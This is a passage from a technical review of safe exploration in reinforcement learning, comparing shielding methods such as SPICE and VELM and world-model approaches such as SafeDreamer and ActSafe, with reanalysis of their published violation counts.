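The safety theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the model's prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability below $\delta_M$. If the agent starts in a safe state and uses the shield, its state after $i$ steps is then safe with probability at least

$$(1-\delta_M)^i.$$

Every plan that passes the check stays safe under errors of up to $\varepsilon$, so a violation requires a larger error. The chance of avoiding such an error is at least $1-\delta_M$ at each step, which gives the product above.

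To find the model error that a given level of safety allows, set the bound to that level and solve for $\delta_M$. For 99% safety over five steps,

$$\delta_M = 1 - 0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.002.$$

The model may therefore make a large error in about 0.2% of steps. If the same reasoning applied at every step of a 200-step run, an error rate of 0.2% would guarantee only a 67% chance of completing the run safely. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would require an error rate of about 0.005%.

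The theorem covers only the steps within the horizon, and it assumes that a safe plan exists each time the shield searches for one. That assumption can fail even if the model is perfect. In the example of the car that can't brake, the shield allows an acceleration of 0.8, and with an unlucky error the car reaches 0.99. Even if the car then only coasts, the next two-step check requires $0.99 + 0.02 \le 1$, which is false, so the action the shield allowed has left it without a safe plan.

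The error rate is fairly easy to measure. If a model makes no large error on about 1,500 new transitions, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.2% in situations like those tested. The transitions can all be safe, and 15 episodes of 100 steps would supply them. But the theorem requires the same accuracy in every state and for every action, including those the agent has never tried. Wagener and colleagues need a similar assumption about their critic, and nobody can check either assumption directly. A one-step model should satisfy it more easily if the same physical law holds everywhere, as in the car example.

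A designer can reduce $\delta_M$ by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$, but this makes the shield more restrictive. With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the car's conditions become $a_0 \le 0.4$ and $a_0 + a_1 \le -0.2$, so a car that can't brake has no permitted plan. Frequent interventions also reduce reward. A second theorem bounds how far the shielded policies fall short of the best safe policy, and the bound weakens as the shield intervenes more often or the model becomes less accurate.

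### Planning for the whole task

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) extends the check from a few steps to the entire task. Its method, VELM, also assumes that the designer can describe the safe states with linear inequalities, but it learns a different kind of model and checks it in the other direction.

The model is an explicit formula. A search program combines state variables, actions and constants using arithmetic, sines and cosines until it finds an expression that fits the recorded transitions. For a cart balancing a pole, the search found that the cart's position increases by 0.02 times its speed at each step. It also found longer formulas for the changes in speed. To allow for noise, VELM adds an error range wide enough to cover every recorded transition.

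VELM then builds a simple controller that imitates the neural policy, using a separate linear rule for each time step. Reachability analysis starts from all possible initial states and calculates, for each time step, a set that contains every state the controller could reach. If any set includes an unsafe state, the algorithm adjusts the controller and tries again, raising the penalty for unsafe states until every set is safe.

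During exploration, the shield accepts the neural policy's action if all its possible results lie inside one of the verified sets up to the next time step. Otherwise it uses the linear controller, which is certain to lead into the next verified set if the model is right. Unlike SPICE, the shield can't run out of safe actions unless the model is wrong. It also does the slow calculation once per policy, while SPICE solves quadratic programs at every step.

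The guarantee has the same form, $(1-\delta_M)^t$, but $t$ now counts every step to the end of the task, so the model must be much more accurate. VELM sets its error range to the largest error in the data. If the formula isn't overfitted, the chance that a new, comparable transition has a larger error is about $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ transitions. About 20,000 transitions would therefore reduce this chance to the 0.005% needed for 99% safety over 200 steps, and again none of them has to be unsafe.

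Wang and Zhu tested both methods on ten simulated tasks with five seeds each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none after its first round, which also runs without a shield. It also intervened less often, in an average of 16.5% of steps across the tasks, compared with 54% for SPICE. On the cart-and-pole task, the rates were 12% and 81%. They attribute SPICE's worse results to its linear approximation, which can trigger unnecessary corrections and miss real dangers.

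The improvement may not be as large on real robots. Short formulas govern many of these simulations, so a search for formulas has a good chance of finding one close to the correct one. Friction, soft ground and worn joints rarely follow short formulas. The comparison itself is also in some doubt, because the two papers may not have tested the same version of SPICE. Wang and Zhu describe its model as a neural network, while Anderson and colleagues report using piecewise-linear regression.

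Learned models, like formulas, can allow a longer look ahead. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains controllers with reachability proofs over neural models and lengthens the verified horizon in stages. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, including Greg Anderson of SPICE, 2026) replaces the many local approximations with a single learned linear model. This model can use a larger set of features computed from the state, which lets it represent some nonlinear behaviour. A shorter version of the paper reports significantly fewer violations than leading methods in tasks with many state variables, where earlier shields were often too slow.

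### Avoiding the unshielded first round

A safe policy known in advance can protect the agent before it has a good model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes a linear backup controller and a set of states that the agent never leaves under that controller. The agent starts inside this set. It may take a step with the task policy only if the backup controller could then return it to the set within a fixed number of steps, with high enough probability.

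They calculate this probability with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded data. An unfamiliar action therefore looks risky even if the average prediction is harmless. The failure probabilities allowed at each step must add up to the total allowed for the run, so a 1% limit over 200 steps allows 0.005% per step. The proof also requires a calibrated model, and they say calibration usually takes little time. The method had no violations in their simulated tasks.

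The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026) likewise falls back on a conservative policy when it can't rule out danger with its learned model. Wendl and colleagues prove that the method is safe throughout learning, and they tested it in simulation and on real hardware. A designer who has such a policy can avoid the random first round of SPICE and VELM. For a legged robot, the policy might be to stand still, provided that the robot can return to a stable stance from any state it reaches while exploring.

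## Violations counted in a direct comparison

The experiment behind the claim uses the ten simulated tasks from the REVEL paper. Anderson and colleagues trained SPICE and two other methods on each task, with nine random seeds per task, and counted how often the agent broke the safety rule during training. They limited each run to 48 hours.

### The two baselines

The first baseline is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits average cost. Unlike SPICE, it has no shield and doesn't learn a model of the environment. If SPICE has fewer violations than CPO, either difference could be the reason.

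The second baseline, CSC-MBPO, is a better test. It combines a conservative safety critic (CSC) with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which trains a policy on simulated episodes and is also used in SPICE. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' code wasn't available, so Anderson and colleagues replaced the symbolic shield in their own program with a conservative critic. They kept the rest the same, so a difference in violations between the two methods should come from the shield.

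(They also tried MPC-RCE, another model-based method, but it completed only 162 episodes on average in two days, so they left it out.)

CSC-MBPO is not the full method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, though. The original also penalises the policy for estimated risk and keeps each policy update small. If CSC-MBPO differs from SPICE only in its shield, it has neither feature.

The threshold also seems to be different. Sauer (2025) re-ran the published code for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and describes a critic with a fixed threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The original threshold changes with the failure rate and is far stricter. At 0.1, an action with a 10% chance of failure on the next step scores 0.099 and passes. The agent also takes the first proposal that passes, whereas the original picks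 the least risky of up to 100. If Anderson and colleagues used the same settings, their baseline was far more permissive than the method it represents.

### The published counts

The last column here is arithmetic on the published counts. A ratio above 1 means that SPICE had fewer violations than the critic version.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE | CSC-MBPO ÷ SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 | 398 |
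| Road with a speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same in two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 | 1.56 |
| Road with noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Road with noise in two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 | 1.19 |
| Obstacle beside the path | 708 | 124 | 2 | 62 |
| Obstacle in the path | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 | 0.95 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 | 2.16 |
| Following another car | 684 | 137 | 286 | 0.48 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 | 0.90 |

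Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 73% fewer violations than CSC-MBPO on average. This figure comes from the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the product of $n$ ratios raised to the power $1/n$. Two tasks have no ratio because nobody violated anything, and the other eight give

$$(398 \times 1.56 \times 1.19 \times 62 \times 0.95 \times 2.16 \times 0.48 \times 0.90)^{1/8} \approx 3.77.$$

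By this measure, the critic version had 3.77 times as many violations on a typical task, which makes the reduction relative to it $1 - 1/3.77$, or 73%. A geometric mean is a reasonable choice for ratios because a doubling on one task cancels a halving on another. An ordinary average of the same eight ratios would be 58, almost entirely because of the mountain car task.

But the geometric mean is very sensitive to changes in small counts. If SPICE had had four violations instead of two in the task with an obstacle beside the path, the mean would drop from 3.77 to 3.45. Two more violations in the task with an obstacle *in* the path would not visibly change it.

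### The same counts, added up differently

Other summaries of the same table are less favourable to SPICE. The figures in the next two paragraphs are also calculated from the published counts.

SPICE had 4,607 violations over the ten tasks, 44% fewer than CSC-MBPO's 8,181. The mountain car task alone accounts for two-thirds of the difference. SPICE had fewer violations on five tasks, more on three, and the same number on two. A fair coin gives at least five heads in eight throws 36% of the time, so winning five of the eight untied tasks is weak evidence by itself.

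Without the mountain car and the obstacle beside the path, the mean ratio drops to about 1.09, or 8% fewer violations. Nothing suggests that those two results are wrong, and it would be unfair to judge the method without them, but the two shields were about equally safe on average across the other six tasks. The 73% figure averages those six tasks, where the symbolic shield made little consistent difference, with two where it prevented nearly all violations.

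SPICE's advantage over CPO is broader. It had fewer violations on all eight tasks where any occurred, and the mean ratio of 9.48 is still 2.8 without the same two tasks. CSC-MBPO, the critic version, also beat CPO by a factor of about 2.5 on the same measure, so some of SPICE's lead over CPO may come from the model-based training that both methods use.

There is another reason not to rely heavily on the two decisive tasks. The REVEL paper had already run CPO on all ten tasks and reported very different counts. For the mountain car it reported 3.6 violations per run, against 2,374 here, and for the obstacle beside the path 1.0, against 708. For the noisy one-dimensional road it reported 8,526, against 0 here. The length of training, the cost limit or the environments themselves must have changed between the two papers. The number of violations on these tasks therefore depends at least as much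 on the settings as on the algorithm.

Anderson and colleagues don't say whether the table gives totals or averages over the nine seeds, or how many episodes each count covers. Under the 48-hour limit, a method that computes slowly may complete fewer episodes and so have fewer chances to fail. The table also has no measure of spread between seeds. SPICE had only 5% more violations than the critic version for the obstacle in the path and 12% more for the loop, and differences that small could easily be noise.

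### Why the critic sometimes did better

The third loss, in the car-following task, is harder to dismiss because SPICE had about twice as many violations as the critic version. Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. The shield relies on a linear approximation of its model, which can be quite inaccurate. It also checks only five steps ahead, while the critic estimates long-run cost and can intercept an action that leads to a violation much later.

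The second reason fits car-following well. Suppose a car is 1.5 metres behind another, closing at 2 metres per second, and needs 2 metres to stop closing the gap. A crash is already certain, but a five-step check finds no collision, because the gap shrinks by at most 1 metre in five steps of 0.1 seconds if the car doesn't accelerate. An accurate critic with a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1 would flag a certain collision up to 229 steps ahead.

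Wang and Zhu saw the same difficulty when they tested VELM on this task. VELM's shield sometimes had to intervene well before the final steps, because waiting would have made a crash unavoidable. When they ran SPICE on this task, its shield changed the action in 78% of steps, so rare intervention can't explain its poor result.

Car-following is also one of the tasks where accumulated errors made very long horizons less safe, so the two reasons are connected. To separate them, one could simply give the shield the simulator's exact equations instead of a learned model and a linear approximation. Any violations that remained would be due mainly to the short horizon.

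The comparison may also be unfair to the critic. Anderson and colleagues tried several horizons on the same ten tasks, found that five worked well on most of them, and used it throughout, although tuning the horizon for each task would generally have given better results. They don't report a similar search over the critic's threshold, and a stricter threshold might have prevented many of its violations.

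### Data needs and other explanations

The claim about unsafe trajectories depends on an experiment that was meant to show that SPICE is more data-efficient. But the researchers didn't control how many unsafe trajectories each shield learned from, so they couldn't observe how a shield's accuracy depended on that number.

With the obstacle in the path, the critic version had 1,773 violations. If the counts are averages over seeds, the critic had plenty of examples after its first thousand collisions with the one fixed obstacle, so its later violations more likely came from a permissive threshold, errors in the network or the changing task policy. The total doesn't show whether ten or a hundred collisions would have been enough to train it.

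The timing of the violations would be more informative than their number. If a critic works well once it has been trained on enough failures, most of its violations should come early in training. Violations that continue at a steady rate would suggest that the critic is poor at blocking unsafe actions however much data it has.

Anderson and colleagues also compared the methods early in training, on a task where a robot had to cross a plane and avoid a forbidden area. After 300 episodes, they sampled 100 trajectories from each method and plotted the worst. The worst trajectory was safe for SPICE but unsafe for CPO and CSC-MBPO. The researchers add that CSC-MBPO needed much more training data to find a good policy. This supports the idea that SPICE learns faster, but the worst of 100 is a harsh measure, because a policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the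 sample. The comparison was also made after equal numbers of episodes, not equal numbers of unsafe episodes.

#### Who knew where the danger was

The two shields started with different information. SPICE's shield receives the set of unsafe states directly, as the pseudocode in the conference version by Anderson and colleagues shows. They describe the critic as learning a neural safety signal and do not mention giving it this set. The cost in their problem is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so the critic apparently had to discover the unsafe states by entering them.

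The critic could easily have used a more informative training signal. SPICE describes a safe region by linear inequalities $Px + q \le 0$, and the largest component of $Px + q$ is already a graded safety signal. For a speed limit of 1, the signal is $v - 1$, so a speed of 0.9 gives −0.1. A critic trained on this signal could have learned from runs without violations.

The comparison therefore changes both the knowledge of the unsafe region and how the shield uses that knowledge, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from weakest preconditions.

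On the pendulum, SPICE had fewer than half as many violations as the critic version. Yet when Wang and Zhu ran SPICE on the pendulum, its shield intervened in 0.00 of the steps, rounded to two decimals. If the same was true in the original experiment, the shield can't have blocked many dangerous actions, and the lower count must have some other cause. The critic's interventions may have disturbed learning, for example. The two experiments may not have used the same version of SPICE, so this is only a reason to doubt that the shield explains the lower count.

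### Later runs of the same methods

Sauer repeated the comparison between the two shields on three of the ten tasks, using five seeds and 5 million training steps. Every run ended at the first violation, so each violation corresponds to exactly one unsafe trajectory. The average number per training run, with the standard deviation between seeds, was:

| Task | CPO | Critic version | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
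| Loop around an obstacle | 1,439 ± 557 | 353 ± 103 | 47 ± 29 |
| Obstacle in the path | 1,140 ± 620 | 383 ± 217 | 29 ± 16 |
| Road with a speed limit in two dimensions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original experiment, SPICE had narrowly lost to the critic version on the first two tasks. Here it had about one-eighth and one-thirteenth as many violations. With five seeds, the differences are roughly six and four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The overall ranking appears to have held, with a much larger gap than in the original table when its two extreme tasks are excluded.

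The ranking is less impressive once task performance is included. In the loop task, SPICE learned only to keep its distance from the obstacle, and none of the methods completed the loop. In the task with the obstacle in the path, both SPICE and the critic version earned less reward than CPO. Sauer found that both trained policies stayed far from the obstacle but struggled to reach the goal. An agent that stays far from an obstacle will rarely hit it, even if its shield is inaccurate. In the loop task, the critic version reached the far corner, so it probably spent more time where a collision was possible than SPICE did.

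In the original paper, by contrast, SPICE's reward was close to CPO's in most tasks and about the same as CSC-MBPO's. Wang and Zhu also found a substantial loss of reward compared with an unconstrained agent, and attributed it to frequent interventions. It would be fairer to compare violations per successful run, as in the ratio that Thananjeyan and colleagues used.

Sauer's runs are not an exact replication. He corrected bugs in the code, and he recorded no violations on the two-dimensional road, where the original paper had counts of 41 to 103, which suggests that the settings also differed. He suspects that the speed limit was too generous. He tuned CPO and several other algorithms but not the two shielded ones, because they trained too slowly, so the comparison between the shields was at least even in this respect.

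He had planned to test both methods on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of the Safety Gym environments, but neither would run. The robots there detect objects with a laser scanner, and most of its readings are exactly zero because nothing is in range. The software that learns the one-step model discarded these readings, which left it with no data. Adding noise and strengthening the regularisation helped for a while, but the model still failed to converge reliably. The critic version was affected only because it trains its policy with the same learned model, which a critic that learns directly from real transitions wouldn't have needed.

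Wang and Zhu used SPICE as a baseline on six of the original tasks and four new ones, but they didn't include a conservative critic. Their results therefore don't show whether SPICE is better than a critic, or how many failures a critic needs.

### A direct test

A direct test of the claim would vary the number of unsafe trajectories while holding the amount of data constant. In the closest existing test, Thananjeyan and colleagues shrank the dataset for their block-lifting task, but this removed safe and unsafe transitions together.

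The experimenter could record a large pool of runs on one task and assemble training sets of 50,000 transitions each, with 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 unsafe trajectories per set. On each set, the experimenter would train a cost critic and a one-step model for SPICE, then stop all learning. Both shields would then supervise the same fixed task policy in a simulator. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 episodes would produce about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10%.

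A shield that blocks everything would have no violations, so the experimenter should adjust the critic's threshold and SPICE's error margin until both methods block the same share of safe actions. The experimenter should also assemble each set many times with different unsafe trajectories, because some failures are more informative than others.

If the claim is right, SPICE's failure rate should be low even with no unsafe trajectories in the data and should hardly change as they are added, while the critic's rate should start high and fall. The number of unsafe trajectories at which the critic's rate becomes acceptable would give a specific figure for that task in place of "several".

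Two additional shields would show where any advantage comes from. One is a critic trained on the graded signal from SPICE's own inequalities. If it also does well without unsafe trajectories, the ordinary critic's problem is the 0/1 signal. The other simulates a few hundred candidate plans with a neural one-step model and checks them against the same unsafe region, without symbolic reasoning. If it matches SPICE, one-step prediction and a known unsafe region are enough to explain why SPICE needs less data, and the weakest preconditions contribute something else, such as speed or a guarantee.

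## Training on imagined failures

A learned one-step model can check actions, as in SPICE, but it can also simulate trajectories for training a cost critic. Some of these trajectories end in failure without damaging a robot. The agent can therefore use a critic, which predicts further ahead than a one-step check, and get many of the unsafe trajectories from the model instead of from real accidents.

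The agent acts in the real environment and stores its transitions. A neural network, often called a world model, learns from these transitions to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, the model simulates what the policy would do over the next few steps. Each simulated state gets a cost label, either from a rule the designer wrote or from a second network, the cost predictor. The critic trains on the labelled runs and helps control the agent in the real environment. This produces new data for the world model, and the loop repeats.

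The car in the SPICE example must not exceed a speed of 1. Suppose it has never driven faster than 0.4. Its model has learned $v' = v + 0.1a$. If the simulated car starts at 0.4 and accelerates by 1 at every step, it reaches 1.1 after seven steps. The designer's rule gives this state a cost of 1, and the recursion passes the cost back to the first acceleration, so the critic learns from an unsafe trajectory that never happened. A cost predictor trained only on the real drives would have had only zero costs to learn from, and would probably have labelled the speed of 1.1 as safe.

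### When the designer marks the unsafe states

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, rely on a rule of this kind. The designer specifies the unsafe states, such as those in which a robot has fallen, but not the states from which a fall is already unavoidable. The agent has no separate cost critic and no filter on its actions. Instead, its ordinary value estimate includes a penalty: in training, a run that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and loses $C$ at every step. The penalty must be large enough that no reward collected on the way can make up for it:

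$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps before an unavoidable failure occurs. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, $C$ must exceed 0.106. Repeated forever, a penalty of this size is equivalent to a single loss of about 10.6 at the time of failure. An agent that can no longer avoid failure can collect at most 9.6 in discounted reward over its last ten steps, and the loss cancels this reward even after being discounted over the same ten steps.

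The penalty must therefore be set to match the delay before failure. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) object in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* that the method assumes failure within a fixed time. If a failure took 30 steps instead of 10, the same penalty would leave a doomed action with a value of up to 18, and the agent might prefer it to a safe action that earns little reward.

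The safety proof assumes a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and it values each action by the worst state in that set. If some action's value is at least the lowest return that a permanently safe agent could earn, the agent's highest-valued action is safe. Thomas and colleagues expect that this condition can hold near the recorded states but may fail far from them. The proof doesn't cover their working algorithm, which averages over several neural models instead of using the worst case because averaging worked better in their tests.

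They tested it on four simulated robots, counting a fall as a violation or, for one robot, its head touching the ground. Simulated runs lasted 10 steps, and simulated transitions made up 90% of each training batch. The algorithm earned similar or better rewards than model-free methods, including Recovery RL and the masking method of Srinivasan and colleagues, with a fraction of their violations. The paper plots the violations but doesn't list totals.

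The algorithm was given the unsafe states in advance and the rival critics weren't, as in the comparison between SPICE and its critic version. With their tuned settings, those critics could also flag an inevitable fall only one to three steps ahead, according to the $\gamma^k$ calculation.

With $C = 0$, the same algorithm used the same kind of model but had more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the improvement. The full algorithm combines a learned model with a known unsafe region, as SPICE does, but uses no symbolic reasoning.

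### When the agent must learn the labels

There is no simple rule for identifying unsafe video-game screens, as with the camera images that SPICE can't handle. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) therefore train a cost predictor in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. An expert's rule labels every real state during play, but the agent has to predict the labels of the states it imagines.

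Their world model is DreamerV2, an existing system that compresses the screen into an internal state and predicts how this state changes after each action. It learns partly by reconstructing the screen and predicting the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli add a network that predicts the cost of each state, with a target of 0 for safe states and a constant $C$ for violations. When the timing of a violation is uncertain, this network can spread the cost over several consecutive states. Another network predicts whether a state is a violation, and the critics exclude all costs after the first violation, so their estimates should never exceed $C$.

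From each recorded screen in a training batch, the system imagines the next 15 steps. The task policy learns from the predicted rewards. A separate safe policy learns to minimise the predicted costs, with its own critic to estimate costs beyond the imagined steps. Two further critics estimate the future costs if the task policy stays in control. The system uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overstating the risk, whereas a conservative critic is designed to overstate it.

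Before each real action, the world model simulates 512 runs of 15 steps under the task policy. The shield adds up the predicted costs of each run, plus the critics' estimate for its final state. A run counts as unsafe if the total is at least $0.97\,C$, the discounted cost of a violation that is certain to happen about 30 steps ahead. The task policy stays in control only if at least 99% of the runs count as safe, so six unsafe runs are enough to hand control to the safe policy.

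The critics extend the check beyond the simulated steps. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot on a grid where a conveyor belt leads into acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead will step onto the belt, because the acid is further away. If a critic has learned the cost of standing on the belt, the robot can avoid it without looking further ahead.

However, a critic returns an average, and the threshold is close to $C$. If a simulated run ends in a state with a 90% chance of a violation, the critic's estimate is at most $0.9\,C$, and the run can still count as safe. Beyond the first 15 steps, the check therefore mainly catches violations that are almost certain.

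The number of simulated runs matters less than the accuracy of the model. By the paper's formula, 512 runs estimate the share of safe futures to within 9 percentage points with 99.95% probability, but this assumes the model's dynamics are perfect. If they are wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error from the model.

#### Violations in two games

In Assault, the agent must not get hit by a laser or let its weapon overheat. In Seaquest, it controls a submarine that must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface at the wrong time. The table gives the violations over the whole of training and the best score in any episode:

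| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest. Both agents in each game used DreamerV2, so the world model itself can't explain the reductions. But Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and they call the results preliminary.

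The shielded agent still broke the rules often, about once every 78 seconds in Assault and once every 136 seconds in Seaquest at 60 frames per second. These rates include the failures that the cost predictor learned from. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the violations after the first few hundred, although later stages of a game may bring new dangers. The experiment shows that a critic trained in imagination can prevent real violations, but it doesn't show that the critic can learn from only a few of them.

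### Choosing among imagined plans

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares many possible plans instead of switching between two policies. Its agent uses a world model to simulate a set of action sequences and predict the reward and cost of each. It scales the predicted cost up to a full run, so a cost of 0.03 over 15 steps becomes 2 over 1,000 steps. If too few plans stay within the cost limit, the agent favours the plans with the lowest cost. Otherwise it considers only the safe plans and favours those with the highest reward. It then samples new plans similar to the best ones, repeats the process several times and executes the first action of the final plan.

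One version adds a cost critic to estimate the costs that come after the plan ends. Another saves time by training a policy on 15-step imagined runs, with an adjustable penalty on cost, so that it doesn't have to plan before every action.

On five tasks with camera images, the version without planning earned similar rewards to LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, and had 94.3% lower costs. These results are for policies after two million training steps, so they give little information about the number of violations during learning.

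Another of their baselines helps explain why a critic is still useful. This planner used the exact simulator, so it made no prediction errors, but it had no cost critic. It struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its limited horizon. The same explanation would fit SPICE's poor result in the car-following task.

### Starting from a safe policy

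An untrained world model can't predict which first steps are safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) therefore assumes that the designer has at least one policy that respects the cost limit. This policy could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

ActSafe expands its initial set of safe policies. For each policy in the set, it calculates the highest expected cost under any model consistent with the data. It then adds new policies that are similar enough to a safe one. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a known policy costs at most 20. A new policy whose cost can differ from the known policy's by at most 4 can join the set, but one whose cost might differ by 8 can't. If more data lower the known policy's maximum cost from 20 to 15, the second new policy can join too.

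To get such data quickly, the agent first ignores the task reward and picks the safe policy for which the model's predictions are most uncertain. It pursues the reward only after a fixed number of episodes. Without this phase, the best policy might remain outside the safe set.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is guaranteed to stay within the limit in every episode. Besides the initial safe set, the proof assumes a known cost function, Gaussian noise and sufficiently smooth dynamics. These assumptions make it possible to build a calibrated model, one whose error ranges contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability.

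In pendulum and cart-and-pole simulations, ActSafe used a Gaussian process as its model and incurred no cost during its ten exploration episodes. With camera images, the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a neural network with random weights can't ensure safety. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but at 1,000 steps per run it amounts to 200 runs with no penalty for failure.

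One of those methods was the version of SafeDreamer without planning, which generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward, contrary to the results of Huang and colleagues. Yarden As had also led the work on LAMBDA, so familiarity with the method may have affected the comparison. Either way, the 94.3% figure may not hold under other settings.

#### Keeping the risks in simulation

Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER is probably the strongest recent example of this approach. It also starts with a safe policy, which takes over whenever the predicted cost becomes too high. Its critic estimates the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy, as in SAILR, and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

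Ignoring discounting, suppose the cost limit for a run is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. The critic predicts a further cost of 3 if the agent takes its proposed action, and adds 4 for uncertainty. The total is 11, so the safe policy takes over. If more data reduce the uncertainty penalty to 1, the total is 8 and the agent can take the action.

The task policy can explore dangerous behaviour freely in simulation. A simulated run ends when the safe policy would take over, and the task policy receives the reward that the safe policy would be expected to collect from then on. It therefore learns to avoid interventions when it can get more reward by itself.

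Wendl and colleagues trained safe policies in simulations with slightly wrong physics, then continued training them under the correct physics. On all five tasks, the highest cost recorded during training stayed within the limit. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions on the real car, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the reward roughly doubled compared with the initial policy.

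These results concern average cost, normally taken over 128 runs in the simulated tasks, not the number of violations, so individual runs could still exceed the limit. The initial policy also contains prior knowledge, which in one experiment came from two million recorded transitions. SOOPER shows that an agent can keep costs low while learning in the real world, but not that the whole process, including preparation, needs few unsafe examples.

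The proofs for both SOOPER and ActSafe also assume that cost changes gradually from one state to the next. The 0/1 signal that makes real failures so important for a critic jumps at the edge of the unsafe region, so neither guarantee strictly applies to it.

### What the model can't supply

If the designer doesn't specify the unsafe states, the cost predictor has the same problem as the all-zero critic. The world model of a walking robot that has never fallen might still simulate a fall, but the cost predictor will probably give it a cost of zero. The critic can then train on thousands of simulated falls and learn to predict zero cost for them.

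After one real fall, the cost predictor can learn that a torso on the floor is a failure. The model can then simulate many other falls, from different speeds and starting positions, so the robot doesn't have to go through each one. This could prevent many accidents.

Simulated failures aren't independent evidence of how often real failures occur. Suppose a tile makes a robot slip on 2% of steps, but the robot slips only 3 times in the 300 steps recorded. A model that matches these data will simulate slips on 1% of steps. Simulating a million steps will give a more precise estimate of that 1%, but it won't bring the estimate closer to the true 2%.

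The model also can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from its data. If the robot has never stepped on a wet tile, the model has no basis for simulating a slip there. Marking the fallen position as unsafe doesn't help, because no simulated run on the tile reaches it. Even if the model correctly predicts that the robot's arm will touch a hot stove, the predicted cost is zero when neither the designer nor the data connects the stove with harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that simulating the costs of a plan can't identify real hazards that the cost function omits.

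#### Errors near the boundary

Small model errors matter most near the edge of the safe region. Suppose the car is travelling at 0.85 and its model predicts that each unit of acceleration adds 0.09 to its speed, when it actually adds 0.1. Two steps at an acceleration of 0.8 would bring the car to 0.994 in simulation but 1.01 in reality, so the simulation would miss a violation. If the model instead predicts an increase of 0.11 per unit, two steps at 0.7 would produce a false violation, because the car would reach 1.004 in simulation but only 0.99 in reality.

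A world model trained on camera images can miss a hazard because the hazard is small. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, so a laser ten pixels long covers only 0.03% of it. A model could reconstruct the screen almost perfectly and still omit the laser. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the model's internal state and the training signal from image reconstruction both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce costs.

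Errors also build up over many steps, as they do in SPICE. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies entirely inside a video world model, reports this problem in long simulated runs. Thomas and colleagues restart from recorded states and simulate only 10 steps at a time, while Goodall and Belardinelli stop after 15 and use a critic to estimate what happens after that. But that critic learns from the same simulated runs, so it can inherit the model's errors.

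Better data from near the safety boundary would help, but an effective safety mechanism keeps the agent from going there to collect it. The policy also makes hidden dangers more likely to cause real failures, because it learns to choose whatever looks best in the simulation. If the model misses the risk of a shortcut, the policy will tend to take that shortcut, and the danger is then discovered through a real accident.

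Pessimism about uncertain predictions reduces this risk. In the pendulum and cart-and-pole experiments by As and colleagues, a version of ActSafe that relied on the model's average prediction broke the safety rules during exploration. The pessimistic version did not, but it ended with a lower reward.
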